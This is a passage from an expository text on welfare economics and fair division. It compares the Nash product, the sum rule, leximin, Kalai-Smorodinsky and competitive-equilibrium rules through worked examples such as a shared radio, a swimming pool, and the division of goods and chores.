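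The theorem's relevance to fairness is less clear. Nash described the solution both as a fair bargain and as what rational people should expect to get, and he interpreted the symmetry condition as equal bargaining skill. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) derives the solution again by modelling the steps of a negotiation as a game. This makes the product more convincing as a prediction of what two bargainers will agree to, but a planner can't infer from that how to treat a whole population.

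### From bargaining to social welfare

Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, extended the product of gains from bargaining to social welfare. They replaced the no-deal outcome with an *origin*, an alternative that is among the worst possible for everyone in society. They listed criteria that a reasonable social ranking should satisfy and proved that the product of people's gains over the origin satisfies them. The origin is only a reference point for measuring gains, so nobody has to be able to walk away from a deal.

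The origin also gets us around Arrow's theorem. When we compare two outcomes, von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities alone give two numbers for each person, which isn't enough. The origin adds a third. If Ada has utility 0 at the origin, 1 in outcome x and 9 in outcome y, then on every permitted numbering her gain over the origin is nine times as large in y as in x. If Ben has 0 at the origin, 36 in x and 25 in y, his gain in y is always 25/36 of his gain in x. Multiplying the two ratios gives 6.25, which is more than 1, so y has the larger product of gains. We can reach this result without comparing Ada's units with Ben's.

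Maximising the product of gains requires a weaker version of Arrow's fourth condition, because the ranking of x and y depends on how people feel about a third outcome. Shilov and colleagues use a version that lets the comparison depend on at most one reference outcome. Together with continuity and a weak Pareto principle, this version leads to a product in which each person's gain has its own exponent. The exponents can represent differences in bargaining power or importance, and adding symmetry makes them equal.

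### Ignoring each person's scale

A shorter argument for the product resembles the one for the sum rule. With everyone's zero fixed and all utilities positive, it lets us multiply each person's utilities by a different positive number, whereas the argument for the sum rule let us add a different constant to each person's utilities.

Suppose (4, 1) ranks above (2, 2). If we halve the first person's utilities and double the second's, the profiles become (2, 2) and (1, 4), so (2, 2) must rank above (1, 4). By symmetry, (1, 4) is as good as (4, 1), so (2, 2) ranks above (4, 1), which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out ranking (2, 2) above (4, 1), so the two must be equally good.

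The same steps show that any profile (a, b) is as good as the equal profile with the same product, in which both people have √(ab). Of two equal profiles, the one with the larger product gives both people more, so it is better by the Pareto principle. Two people's profiles therefore rank by their products. In a larger group, we can apply the argument to two people at a time, so (a, b, c) is as good as (ab, 1, c), which is as good as (abc, 1, 1). Moulin notes that the result doesn't require separability.

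The rule compares only outcomes that give everyone positive utility. If someone likes none of the radio stations, her utility is 0 whatever the group plays, so every product is 0 and the rule can't rank the outcomes until we leave her out. Negative utilities are worse, because the rule would rank (−3, −4), with a product of 12, above (2, 5), with a product of 10.

The shared radio example illustrates independence of scale. Suppose we triple person 1's utility, so that an hour of station a is worth 3 to her instead of 1. Under the sum rule, station a now plays all day, because an hour of it adds 3 and an hour of c, d or e adds 2. Under leximin, station a's share falls from 2/7 to 2/17, because person 1 needs only a third as much time to reach any given level of utility. Under the Nash product, station a keeps its fifth of the day, because tripling her utility triples the product for every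 schedule.

So person 1 could gain under the sum rule by exaggerating her enthusiasm, and under leximin by understating it. Neither would help her under the product rule. Moulin considers this a great advantage when utilities measure subjective tastes.

But sometimes the strength of a preference matters. Suppose Ada needs a shared generator to run a machine that relieves severe pain, while Ben wants it for his stereo. If each person's utility is proportional to their hours of use, maximising the product gives each of them half the day, however bad the pain is. We seem to know enough here to give Ada more time, so anyone who accepts independence of scale because nobody can measure the difference between her need and Ben's wish has to explain this result.

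The division that maximises the product also depends on how quickly each person's utility levels off. One of Moulin's exercises divides $100 between two people whose utilities are x^(2/3) and x^(1/3), where x is the money each gets. The second person's utility levels off faster, so she is more cautious about gambles. If gains are measured from getting nothing, maximising the product gives her $33.33 and the other person $66.67. This is plausible as a prediction, since a cautious bargainer will accept less to avoid the risk of no deal, but it is harder to see why a planner should give her less.

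### Choosing the zero

Now let us return person 1 to her original scale and add 1 to her utility from every station. She still makes the same choices. The table shows the share of the day that each rule gives to stations a, b, c, d and e:

| Rule | Original utilities | Person 1's utility tripled | 1 added to person 1's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | 0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
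| Nash product | ⅕, ⅕, ⅕, ⅕, ⅕ | ⅕, ⅕, ⅕, ⅕, ⅕ | 0, ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
| Leximin | 2/7, 2/7, 1/7, 1/7, 1/7 | 2/17, 6/17, 3/17, 3/17, 3/17 | 0, ⅖, ⅕, ⅕, ⅕ |

Adding a constant to someone's utility makes no difference under the sum rule, but under the product rule, adding 1 to person 1's utility cuts station a's share of the day from a fifth to zero. This happens because the product gives a small gain less weight the higher the person's utility already is. Adding just ¼ would be enough to take station a off the air.

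If we instead add 1 to all five people's utilities, maximising the product means playing only c, d and e, just as under the sum rule. Persons 1 and 2 hear nothing they like, but their utilities are now 1 rather than 0, so the product is no longer 0. In general, as we lower the common zero by adding larger constants, the differences between people's utilities become small relative to the utilities themselves, and the product ranks outcomes increasingly like the sum.

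This is a problem for an origin that is among the worst possible outcomes for everyone. The product protects people with unusual tastes when the origin is a silent radio. But if the origin is everyone's death, the choice of station changes each person's gain by only a small proportion, and the product behaves like a weighted sum. Each person's weight then depends on how far above the origin she already is, so the choice of origin is the rule's main moral decision and brings back the comparison between people that the product seemed to avoid.

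The swimming pool for the three people at kilometres 0, 2 and 10 shows how much can depend on it. Moulin points out that a natural zero for each person is having the pool next door, but then every other site gives negative utility and we can't use the product. We need to choose a longer trip that counts as zero, and measure each person's gain as the distance she saves compared with it. Suppose there is already a pool in the next town, at kilometre 14, which everyone would use if the three didn't build one. The candidates give these results:

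| What counts as zero | Trips that count as zero (km) | Where the product puts the pool | Resulting trips (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement: everyone uses the pool at 14 | 14, 12, 4 | 8.7 | 8.7, 6.7, 1.3 |
| The worst site on the road for each person | 10, 8, 10 | 3.3 | 3.3, 1.3, 6.7 |
| The same long trip for everyone | 10, 10, 10 | 3.6 | 3.6, 1.6, 6.4 |
| Status quo: an existing pool at 5, which could move | 5, 3, 5 | 5 | 5, 3, 5 |

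With disagreement as the zero, the pool goes close to the person at kilometre 10, who needs it least. She already has a pool 4 km away, so she would refuse to help build one below kilometre 6. This makes sense if the three are negotiating and any of them can refuse a deal. But a town council that can choose the site itself has no obvious reason to reward her for living near another pool. Using disagreement as the zero also gives people a reason to overstate how good their alternatives are, because a higher zero makes their remaining gain smaller and gives it more weight.

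Using each person's worst site as the zero removes this advantage, but the result then depends on sites that nobody would choose. Suppose the council could also build anywhere between kilometres 10 and 20. All three would prefer kilometre 10 to any of these new sites, yet the worst trips become 20, 18 and 10 km, and the pool moves from kilometre 3.3 to 6.7. Nash's independence condition doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when the zero stays fixed.

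The status quo is easy to observe, and measuring gains from it guarantees that nobody loses. In this example it also rules out any change, because moving the pool from kilometre 5 in either direction would lengthen somebody's trip. The same would be true if the pool were at any other point between 0 and 10. For the same reason, maximising the product of gains measured from the present distribution of income could never lead to taxing the rich to help the poor if the rich would lose by it.

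A common standard, such as the same long trip for everyone, avoids these problems, but it requires us to assume that a 10 km trip is equally bad for all three. In the radio example, silence works well as a zero because it is a real option, nobody can do worse, and nobody can use it as a threat. Many decisions have no such outcome, and in those cases the argument for maximising the product is only as strong as the argument for the chosen zero.

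### Equal shares of the possible gain

Scale independence alone doesn't imply maximising the product. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) characterised a different solution for two people, which gives each person the same fraction of her largest possible gain and makes that fraction as large as possible. Multiplying one person's utilities by 10 multiplies both her gain and her largest possible gain by 10, so the fraction stays the same.

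Moulin compares the two solutions in an example about sales. Ann and Bob represent two companies that share a shop. They can run it in mode a, b or c, or divide the year among them, but they can't pay each other. Annual sales are in thousands of dollars:

| Mode | Ann's sales | Bob's sales | Ann's gain over her minimum | Bob's gain over his minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 60 | 80 | 30 | 0 |
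| b | 50 | 110 | 20 | 30 |
| c | 30 | 150 | 0 | 70 |

Leximin, applied directly to sales, picks mode a simply because Ann's business is smaller, while the sum rule picks c. Moulin thinks the relative size of the businesses is irrelevant here, so he measures each person's gain from the lowest sales they could have. Letting each have their favourite mode for half the year gives gains of (15, 35). Both gain more if they use b for 80% of the year and c for the rest, which gives (16, 38).

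Both solutions mix b and c. If b runs for a fraction y of the year, Ann gains 20y and Bob gains 70 − 40y. The product 20y(70 − 40y) is largest at y = 7/8, which gives gains of (17.5, 35). For Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, we set the two fractions equal:

20y/30 = (70 − 40y)/70.

This gives y = 21/26 and gains of about (16.2, 37.7), so each person gets 54% of their largest possible gain. Under the Nash solution, Ann gets 58% of hers and Bob gets 50% of his. With two people, both solutions always give each person at least half of their largest possible gain. Fair-division theory develops guarantees of this kind much further.

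Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution satisfies Nash's first three conditions but replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with a form of monotonicity. Roth (1979), in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, states this condition as the requirement that nobody should end up worse off if new options become available without changing anyone's largest possible gain.

The Nash solution can violate this. Suppose Ann and Bob discover a mode d, with sales of 46 for Ann and 150 for Bob. Their gains from it are (16, 70), so d is better for Ann than c and just as good for Bob. The largest possible gains are still 30 and 70. Under the Nash solution, the shop switches to d all year, and Ann's gain falls from 17.5 to 16, even though d lets her gain more at every level of Bob's sales above his minimum. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, both benefit, with gains of about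 (20.5, 47.7). A defender of the product can reply that Ann loses less than a tenth of her gain while Bob's doubles. Ann can answer that an improvement in the shop's options shouldn't leave her worse off.

To see why monotonicity singles out equal fractions, suppose utilities are rescaled so that each person's largest possible gain is 1, and let k be the highest fraction that both can get. A smaller feasible set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (k, k) and (0, 1) is unchanged if the two people swap places, so symmetry and efficiency require (k, k) there. If people can always give up some utility, the actual feasible set contains this smaller one, and the largest possible gains are the same in both. By monotonicity, each person must then get at least k in the actual set. No feasible profile gives both people at least k and one of them more, so the solution must be (k, k).

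Another of Moulin's examples shows clearly what Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution loses. Ann and Bob share 10 grams of vitamin X and 10 grams of vitamin Y. Both need a compound that their bodies make from either vitamin, one unit per gram, and each person's utility is the amount they make. Both the Nash solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's give them 10 units each. Then a test shows that Bob makes only half a unit from a gram of Y. The Nash solution still gives them 10 units each, with Bob taking all the X and Ann all the Y. But the most Bob could make from all 20 grams has fallen from 20 units to 15, so Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution now gives Ann 11.4 units and Bob 8.6. Bob gets less of a compound he needs because he makes less of it from Y, even though he takes no Y under either solution.

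Both profiles were feasible before and after the test, but the solution chose (10, 10) before it and (11.4, 8.6) after it. No fixed welfare ordering can produce both choices, so anyone who wants society to rank all profiles first and then pick the best feasible one has to reject the solution. Moulin finds the result unappealing for vitamins but plausible for tastes. If Ann and Bob share free meals at two restaurants and Bob dislikes one of them, he can hardly complain that Ann gets more meals there than he gets at his favourite.

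The solution also has problems with three or more people, and Roth contrasts this with Nash's solution, which generalises easily. For example, suppose a radio has two stations, and Ann likes only the first, Bob only the second, and Cleo both. Cleo is happy whenever the radio is on, so her share of her possible gain is always the sum of Ann's and Bob's. All three get the same share only if the radio is off.

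Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, fixed this by applying leximin to the shares. Ann and Bob then each get half the day, and Cleo is happy all day. His solution keeps efficiency, symmetry, independence of scale and a restricted form of monotonicity. Irrelevant alternatives don't affect it as long as they don't change anyone's largest possible gain.

In Moulin's five-person radio example, everyone's largest possible gain is a full day of music they like, so Imai's solution gives each person 2/7 of the day, the same as leximin. Tripling person 1's utility no longer changes the shares, because her largest possible gain triples too. So people who want to ignore individual utility scales can still put the worst-off first, provided they accept that a full day of music someone likes counts the same for everyone.

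## The case for fair shares: proportionality, no envy and the core

An aunt leaves twelve bottles of wine to Ada and Ben jointly. Ada is hard to please and needs ten bottles to get as much utility as Ben gets from two. Leximin gives Ada ten bottles and Ben two, because that makes their utilities equal. Ben can object that half of the wine was his. A utility profile can't represent this objection, because it leaves out what people received and what they had a claim to.

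Ben's objection rests on the view that fairness means giving people what they are entitled to, and that how much they benefit from it is their own responsibility. This view best suits the setting described in Moulin's *Fair Division of Manna* (2016), where the goods belong to the whole group, nobody did more than the others to create them, each person consumes her share privately, and people are responsible for their own tastes. Inheritances and divorces often come close to this setting. Dividing insulin between a diabetic and a healthy person doesn't, because the diabetic's wish for it reflects a need rather than a taste.

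### Proportional shares and envy

In the 1940s, the Polish mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus, Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster studied how to divide a cake among people who like different parts of it. Endriss credits them with being the first to see that the problem was mathematically interesting. A division is *proportional* if each of n people thinks her own piece is worth at least 1/n of the cake. Two people can always divide a cake proportionally. Ada cuts it into two pieces she values equally, and Ben chooses one. Ada gets exactly half by her own valuation and Ben gets at least half by his, and nobody has to compare her enjoyment with his.

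The test makes most sense when utilities are *additive*, meaning that a share is worth the sum of its parts. If two people inherit a pair of shoes and a single shoe is worthless, they can't both get half the value of the pair.

A division is *envy-free* if nobody prefers another person's share to her own. Benabbou, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations When Valuations Don’t Add up*, trace the idea to a 1967 paper by the economist Duncan Foley. Checking for envy requires only each person's own ranking of the shares. With additive utilities, an envy-free division is also proportional. Ada's values for the n shares add up to her value for the whole, and she values her own share at least as much as any other, so it is worth at least 1/n of the whole to her. With three or more people, a proportional division can still leave envy. Ada may think she has a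 third of the cake while Ben has half and Cleo a sixth, in which case she has her proportional share but envies Ben.

Throwing the whole cake away would also leave nobody envious, so people who want to avoid envy usually also require Pareto efficiency, meaning that no other division is better under the Pareto principle.

Leximin can create envy even if we first correct for people's scales, as Imai's solution does by measuring each person's utility as a fraction of the most she could have. In a variant of one of Moulin's examples, there are four units each of goods X and Y. Ada likes only X and Dan likes only Y. Ben values a unit of X at 3 and a unit of Y at 2, and Cleo has the reverse values. Applying leximin to the fractions gives Ada 1.5 units of X and Ben the other 2.5, so each gets 37.5% of their maximum. Ada envies Ben because he gets more X and she gets nothing else. She gets less X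 because she has no use for Y, so a unit of X provides 25% of her maximum but only 15% of Ben's. Maximising the product of utilities gives them two units of X each.

### Equal budgets

The economist Hal Varian proposed a way to divide goods that is both efficient and envy-free. Everyone receives the same amount of play money, say $1. We then look for prices at which all the goods sell out when each person buys her favorite bundle that she can afford. Economists call the result a *competitive equilibrium from equal incomes*. No one envies another person's bundle, because she could have bought it with her own money.

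*Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2016) gives an example with three goods and four people. The first three people each like only one good, each a different one, and the fourth likes all three equally. In equilibrium each good costs $4/3$. The first three each buy three quarters of their favourite, and the fourth buys a quarter of every good.

Around 1960, Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale found that, when utilities are additive, these equilibrium divisions are exactly the ones that maximise the Nash product. To see why, suppose a division maximises the product, and therefore the sum of the logarithms of people's utilities. Let Uᵢ be person i's total utility and uᵢₐ her value for the whole of good a. Giving her slightly more of good a raises the sum of logarithms at the rate uᵢₐ/Uᵢ. Anyone who receives some of good a must have the highest such rate,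 because otherwise we could increase the product by moving some of it to someone with a higher rate. Let the price pₐ of each good a be this highest rate.

At these prices, everyone spends exactly $1. If person i receives a fraction zᵢₐ of good a, she pays (uᵢₐ/Uᵢ)·zᵢₐ for it, so her payments add up to Uᵢ/Uᵢ = 1. She also couldn't get more utility by spending the dollar differently, because each good gives her uᵢₐ/pₐ units of utility per dollar, which is at most Uᵢ and equals Uᵢ for the goods she buys.

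This argument for the product differs from Nash's. It doesn't rely on bargaining skill, and it has a natural zero, which is receiving none of the goods. It also extends to unequal claims. If the aunt's will gives Ada three times as strong a claim as Ben, we can give her $3 and him $1, and the same steps lead to maximising Ada's utility cubed times Ben's utility.

The equivalence doesn't require additive utilities. Moulin reports that it holds whenever doubling two bundles never changes which one a person prefers. But it fails if everyone must receive a fixed number of items, such as one room each. The competitive rule then no longer maximises the product, and there may be several equilibria that leave people with different utilities.

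Some people will find the outcome in the four-person example unfair. The fourth person gets only a quarter of what everything is worth to her, no more than she would get from an equal split of every good, while each of the others gets three quarters. Imai's version of leximin, which Bogomolnaia and Moulin call the *egalitarian rule*, would give all four people half. Bogomolnaia and Moulin accept the objection that the competitive rule doesn't reward the fourth person for being flexible as valid. But they reply that the egalitarian rule gives her too much, since she ends up with half of every good when her fair share is a quarter.

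With the shared radio, the product did reward flexible listeners, and Moulin counted this in its favour. The cases differ because an hour of one station can please two listeners at once, whereas any part of a private good that the fourth person takes is lost to someone else.

### Goods that nobody can split

When two people want the same painting and only one can have it, envy is unavoidable. The usual fallback is *envy-freeness up to one good*, which allows Ada to envy Ben only if removing one good from his bundle would end her envy.

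Taking turns to pick achieves this when utilities are additive. If Ben picks first, Ada prefers each good she picks to the one that Ben picks next, so only his first pick can make her envious. But taking turns gives everyone almost the same number of goods, and two people may then both gain by swapping one good for several. In *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019) looked for a rule that is also Pareto efficient. Several natural candidates can leave more envy than the condition allows: maximising the sum of utilities, maximising the lowest utility, and finding the competitive equilibrium as if the goods were divisible, then giving each good to someone who bought part of it.

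They proved that maximising the product meets both conditions when utilities are additive. Efficiency is immediate, because making someone better off and nobody worse off would raise the product. For the other condition, suppose that a division maximises the product but Ada would still envy Ben after the removal of any one good from his bundle. Let A be Ada's value for her own bundle, B her value for Ben's, and C Ben's value for his own. Among the goods in Ben's bundle that Ada wants, take the one with the lowest ratio of Ben's value, c, to Ada's value, b. The lowest ratio can't exceed the ratio for the whole bundle, so

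c/b ≤ C/B.

Since Ada would still envy Ben without this good, A + b < B. Multiplying the two inequalities gives c·(A + b) < b·C. If we now move the good to Ada, the product of their utilities becomes

(A + b)(C − c) = A·C + b·C − c·(A + b),

which is greater than A·C. So the original division didn't maximise the product, which is a contradiction. (If there are too few goods for everyone to get something she values, the rule first provides for as many people as possible and then maximises the product among them.)

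The guarantee is weak on its own. If Ada gets a house and Ben a teacup, the division is envy-free up to one good, because Ben's envy would end if we removed the house. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore also use the *maximin share*, the value that a person could be sure of if she divided the goods into n bundles and then received the one she liked least. It isn't always possible to give everyone her full maximin share, though other methods can always provide two thirds of it. Maximising the product guarantees each person at least

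2 / (1 + √(4n − 3))

of hers. This is 62% with two people, 50% with three and 33% with seven, and no better guarantee is possible for the product.

The results on real data were much better. Caragiannis and colleagues tested the rule on 1,281 problems from Spliddit, a non-profit website where users divide 1,000 points among the goods they want to share. In more than 95% of the problems, everyone got her full maximin share, and nobody in any problem got less than three quarters of it. The groups had between two and ten members, about three on average, so the results are weak evidence of how the rule would perform with hundreds of people.

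Spliddit's earlier method had caused complaints. One user, who was dividing furniture with his brothers, tested it on three people and five goods that all three valued equally. The website gave three goods to one person and one to each of the others. This satisfies the maximin share, because any division of five goods into three bundles leaves some bundle with at most one good. Maximising the product of utilities instead gives two people two goods each and the third person one. Spliddit switched to this method in May 2016. Finding the exact maximum is hard in general, but the new program solved every problem on the site in less than three seconds.

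Could another welfare function do as well? Suksompong (2023), in *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods*, proved that, among rules that maximise a sum of the form g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ), only the product guarantees envy-freeness up to one good. This is true even for two people. Suppose Ada values each of four identical paintings at 100 and Ben values each of them at 1:

| Rule | Ada's paintings | Ben's paintings |
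|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | 4 | 0 |
| p = ½ | 4 | 0 |
| Nash product | 2 | 2 |
| p = −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Leximin | 1 | 3 |

Whether someone envies another person doesn't depend on the units of her utility, but all of these rules except the product do. One could reply that everyone should have the same number of points to distribute, as on Spliddit. Then an equal split is best under every rule in the table, although the sum rule ranks all the divisions equally. So the example is persuasive only if there is no good way to put people's utilities on the same scale.

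The rules can also agree when utilities aren't additive. Benabbou and colleagues study cases in which each extra item adds either 0 or 1 to a person's utility, and never adds more once the person has more items. This can happen when a city assigns flats or kindergarten places to groups of families. Leximin and the product then select the same divisions, which are envy-free up to one good and have the largest possible total utility. The three rules gave very different schedules for the radio station, where each listener's utility is also 0 or 1, in large part because the listeners had to share one broadcast.

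The argument for maximising the product of utilities doesn't apply to chores. Suppose Ada's utility is −1 for cooking and −10 for cleaning, while Ben's utilities are the reverse. The product is largest when each does the chore they dislike more. Minimising the product is no better, because giving both chores to one person makes it zero.

If we instead measure everyone's gain compared with doing all the chores alone, maximizing the product of gains no longer guarantees each person a fair share. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo can split cooking and cleaning in any way they like. Ada and Ben mind only cleaning, and Cleo minds both equally. If each person's burden from doing everything is 1, the product is largest when Cleo does all the cleaning and the other two cook. Her burden is then ½, although it would be only ⅓ if each of them did a third of both chores.

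### When everyone receives the same thing

Envy requires people to have separate bundles. The five people who share a radio all hear the same broadcast, so nobody can prefer what someone else receives. Every schedule is therefore envy-free, including one that leaves the radio silent all day.

Proportionality still entitles each of the five to at least the utility she would get from controlling the radio for a fifth of the day. Person 1 would play station a and get 1/5. The sum rule never plays a and leaves her with nothing, so she has a legitimate complaint. Leximin's schedule gives everyone 2/7, so nobody has such a complaint.

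The *core* extends this kind of claim from individuals to groups. A group of s people out of n has a claim to s/n of the day. The group *blocks* a schedule if it could use only that share of the day, with silence for the rest, and make at least one member better off and none worse off. A schedule is in the core if no group blocks it.

Person 1 blocks the sum rule's schedule on her own. Leximin's schedule also fails, because persons 3, 4 and 5 have a claim to three fifths of the day. If they play c, d and e for a fifth of the day each, each of them hears music she likes for 2/5 of the day, compared with 2/7 under leximin. Moulin thought leximin was too generous to persons 1 and 2, and the core supports this judgment, because part of the time leximin gives them comes out of the other three people's share.

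No group blocks the schedule that maximises the product, and the proof works for lotteries over any set of outcomes. Let x be the lottery that maximises the product, and let y be any other lottery. If we replace a small part of x with y, the sum of the logarithms of people's utilities changes at a rate equal to the sum of [uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x)]/uᵢ(x) over all n people. This can't be positive, because x already maximises the sum of logarithms. Therefore

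u₁(y)/u₁(x) + u₂(y)/u₂(x) + … + uₙ(y)/uₙ(x) ≤ n.

Network engineers call this condition *proportional fairness*. Caragiannis and colleagues explain that it means the winners' percentage gains from any move away from x add up to no more than the losers' percentage losses.

Suppose a group of s people could block x by using its share of the probability on y. Each member would get (s/n)·uᵢ(y), which must be at least uᵢ(x) for every member and more for at least one. Each member's ratio uᵢ(y)/uᵢ(x) is then at least n/s, and at least one is larger, so the group's s ratios add up to more than n. The other people's ratios can't be negative, since no utility is below zero, so the total for all n people is also more than n. This contradicts the inequality, so no group can block x.

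We can check the inequality in the radio example, where the product gives persons 1 and 2 a utility of 1/5 and the others 2/5. If y is station a all day, person 1's ratio is 5 and everyone else's is 0. If y is station c all day, persons 3 and 5 have ratios of 2½ each. The total is 5 for every station, and therefore for every schedule without silence.

However, the core usually contains other lotteries. Suppose a and b each play for 20% of the day, d for 40%, and c and e for 10% each. Persons 3 and 4 hear music they like for half the day, and person 5 for only a fifth. No group can block this schedule, though it treats person 5 worse than persons 3 and 4 for no good reason. So in this example, the core is an argument against the sum rule and leximin, but we also need something like symmetry to argue for the product.

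If everyone likes exactly one station, the core contains only one schedule. The fans of each station can claim time in proportion to their number, and these claims add up to the whole day. This schedule also maximises the product of utilities, and Moulin points out that it is the same as letting each person choose the station for 1/n of the time.

Researchers have also drawn on the idea outside scheduling, to select consensus statements for groups. A related concept, the proportional veto core, requires only people's rankings of the outcomes.

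A critic of the core can question whether everyone has an equal claim. When Ada needed a shared generator to relieve severe pain and Ben wanted it for his stereo, maximizing the product of their utilities gave each of them half the day. The core does too, because either of them can block an allocation that gives them less. A defender of fair shares can reply that half of the generator belongs to Ben, without denying that we can compare Ada's pain with his enjoyment. This is reasonable if they bought the generator together, but much less convincing if a hospital owns it.

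The proof for the core also depends on where zero utility is set. It assigns zero to what a blocking group gets for the rest of the day, and assumes that no outcome is worse than this for anyone. If someone found a station painful to hear, her ratio could be negative and the proof would fail.

### When there is more to share

If the goods belong to everyone, it seems nobody should end up worse off when the group finds more of them. Economists call this requirement *resource monotonicity*. A rule that violates it can give people a reason to hide or destroy goods.

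Moulin tests the three rules with two people who combine goods A and B in fixed proportions. For each unit of utility, Jones needs half a unit of A and one of B, while Smith needs one unit of A and half a unit of B. They start with 12 units of each good and then receive 12 more units of B:

| Rule | Jones and Smith with 12 A and 12 B | Jones and Smith with 12 A and 24 B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | 8, 8 | 24, 0 |
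| Nash product | 8, 8 | 12, 6 |
| Leximin | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |

With 24 units of B, only A is scarce. Jones needs half as much A per unit of utility as Smith, so the sum rule gives him all of it. The product rule gives each of them 6 units of A, which lowers Smith's utility from 8 to 6. Leximin leaves both utilities unchanged and the extra B unused.

The competitive equilibrium explains Smith's loss under the product. At first, A and B had the same price, so Smith could in effect trade two of his 6 units of B for two of Jones's units of A. When B became plentiful, its price fell to zero and Smith had nothing of value to trade. But he still gets a utility of 6, which is what half of everything would give him both before and after the change. Someone who cares about fair shares can say that Smith was entitled to half of everything but not to a good price for his B.

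Leximin has the opposite problem. Half of everything would now give Jones a utility of 12, and leximin gives him only 8.

No efficient rule can always guarantee everyone at least the value of an equal split and also satisfy resource monotonicity. Moulin reports this as a general result, and the same example proves it. After B doubles, Jones must get at least 12, which leaves Smith with at most 6. If A doubles instead, Smith must get at least 12, which leaves Jones with at most 6. Neither may lose when a good doubles, so neither can have had more than 6 at the start. But at most 6 each is inefficient, because they could have had 8 each. Moulin reports a similar conflict between efficiency, envy-freeness and resource monotonicity.

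Leximin doesn't always satisfy resource monotonicity either. Ann enjoys hitting a tennis ball against a wall as much as playing a match, while Bob and Chris enjoy only matches. With one racquet, leximin gives Ann the racquet for the whole day. With two, each pair plays for a third of the day, so everyone plays for two thirds of the day and Ann is worse off than with one racquet.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin defend the competitive rule only for additive utilities. They argue that this case matters in practice because most people can't say how much they would value every combination of goods, and users of websites such as Spliddit only assign points to individual goods. With additive utilities, the competitive rule satisfies resource monotonicity, but the egalitarian rule does not.

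They show how the egalitarian rule fails in an example with three people and three goods, a, b and c. Each person values a different good at 3 and the other two at 1, so each gets her favourite. Then the group finds a fourth good, d, which is worth nothing to person 1 and 4 to each of the others. Under the competitive rule, everyone keeps her favourite, and persons 2 and 3 split d. Each of them then has 5 out of a possible 9, which is a smaller fraction than person 1's 3 out of 5. To equalize these fractions, the egalitarian rule takes about 7% of a from person 1 and gives it to the other two. Person 1 therefore ends up worse off because the group found a good that only persons 2 and 3 value.

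Under the egalitarian rule, a person can also get less of a good by valuing it more. In another of their examples, Ada values goods a and b at 2 and 1, while Ben values both at 2. The rule gives Ada 6/7 of a. If her value for a rises to 3, her share of it falls to 4/5. Under the competitive rule, she gets all of a in both cases. Bogomolnaia and Moulin prove that, with additive utilities, valuing a good more never reduces a person's share of it under the competitive rule.

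Their main theorem uses a condition that they call *independence of lost bids*. If someone receives none of a good, lowering her stated value for it to zero shouldn't affect the division. The competitive rule is the only one that satisfies this together with four other conditions:

- The division is efficient.
- It doesn't depend on the names of the people or the goods.
- If two groups of people want entirely separate sets of goods, the rule treats them as two separate problems.
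- If everyone values two goods in the same ratio, combining them into one good changes nobody's utility.

These conditions include neither envy-freeness nor proportionality, so the theorem gives someone who doesn't care about envy a reason to accept the competitive rule, provided she agrees that people's opinions of goods they won't receive should be irrelevant. The egalitarian rule can't satisfy this requirement, because it compares what people get with what all the goods together would be worth to them. A utilitarian who wants everyone's points on a common scale has a similar difficulty, since changing a person's value for one good also changes that person's total.

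Bogomolnaia and Moulin don't extend their defence to goods that people need in fixed proportions, as Jones and Smith do. For these goods, neither rule satisfies resource monotonicity. Both rules are envy-free, but only the egalitarian rule ensures that nobody can gain by misreporting her preferences. Bogomolnaia and Moulin prefer the egalitarian rule in this case and know of no advantage of the competitive rule.

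## Can different people's utilities be put on one scale?

A group can use equal budgets and fair shares to divide goods without asking whether Ada enjoys wine more than Ben does. A group that adds utilities has to ask this, and people disagree about what kind of question it is. The economist Lionel Robbins held in 1938 that treating people as having equal capacities for satisfaction rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". Karni and Weymark quote this remark with approval in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (2024) and defend a rule that depends on it. Harsanyi thought that comparisons between people had a factual basis, and Mongin counts this claim among Harsanyi's three main arguments for utilitarianism. Broome thinks we compare people's benefits by deciding whose should count for more.

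### Why strength of preference isn't enough

Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility still holds if we record how strongly each person prefers one outcome to another but never compare these strengths between people. With two people, we can see directly how one of them becomes Arrow's dictator.

Suppose a welfare ordering satisfies the Pareto principle and does not depend on the zero point or unit of each person's utility scale. Then it can rank two outcomes using only which one each person prefers. If it ranks Ada's preferred outcome above Ben's in one conflict between them, it must do so in every conflict, however little she gains and however much he loses. Otherwise, it must either always rank Ben's preferred outcome higher or treat every conflict as a tie.

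Conflicts between Ada and Ben can't all be treated as ties. If they were, (3, 1) would be as good as (0, 2), because Ada prefers the first and Ben the second. They also disagree about (0, 2) and (1, 0), so those would be equally good too. By transitivity, (3, 1) would then be as good as (1, 0), although both people are better off in (3, 1). The same person must therefore get their way in every conflict.

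The argument assumes that the group looks only at the two outcomes it is comparing. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) opens with a quotation explaining why this matters. To learn from people's preferences that Ada prefers x to y more strongly than Ben prefers y to x, we have to look at how each of them ranks x and y against other options. We therefore have to give up Arrow's fourth condition or find evidence about people's utilities outside their preferences.

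### Comparing by empathy

Harsanyi's impartial observer imagines being each member of the group, with that person's tastes. Arrow called this kind of comparison *extended sympathy*. Its simplest form is a judgement that it would be better to be me in outcome x than you in outcome y. Someone who could make such judgements about everyone, and about lotteries over who to be, would have a common scale for everyone's utilities.

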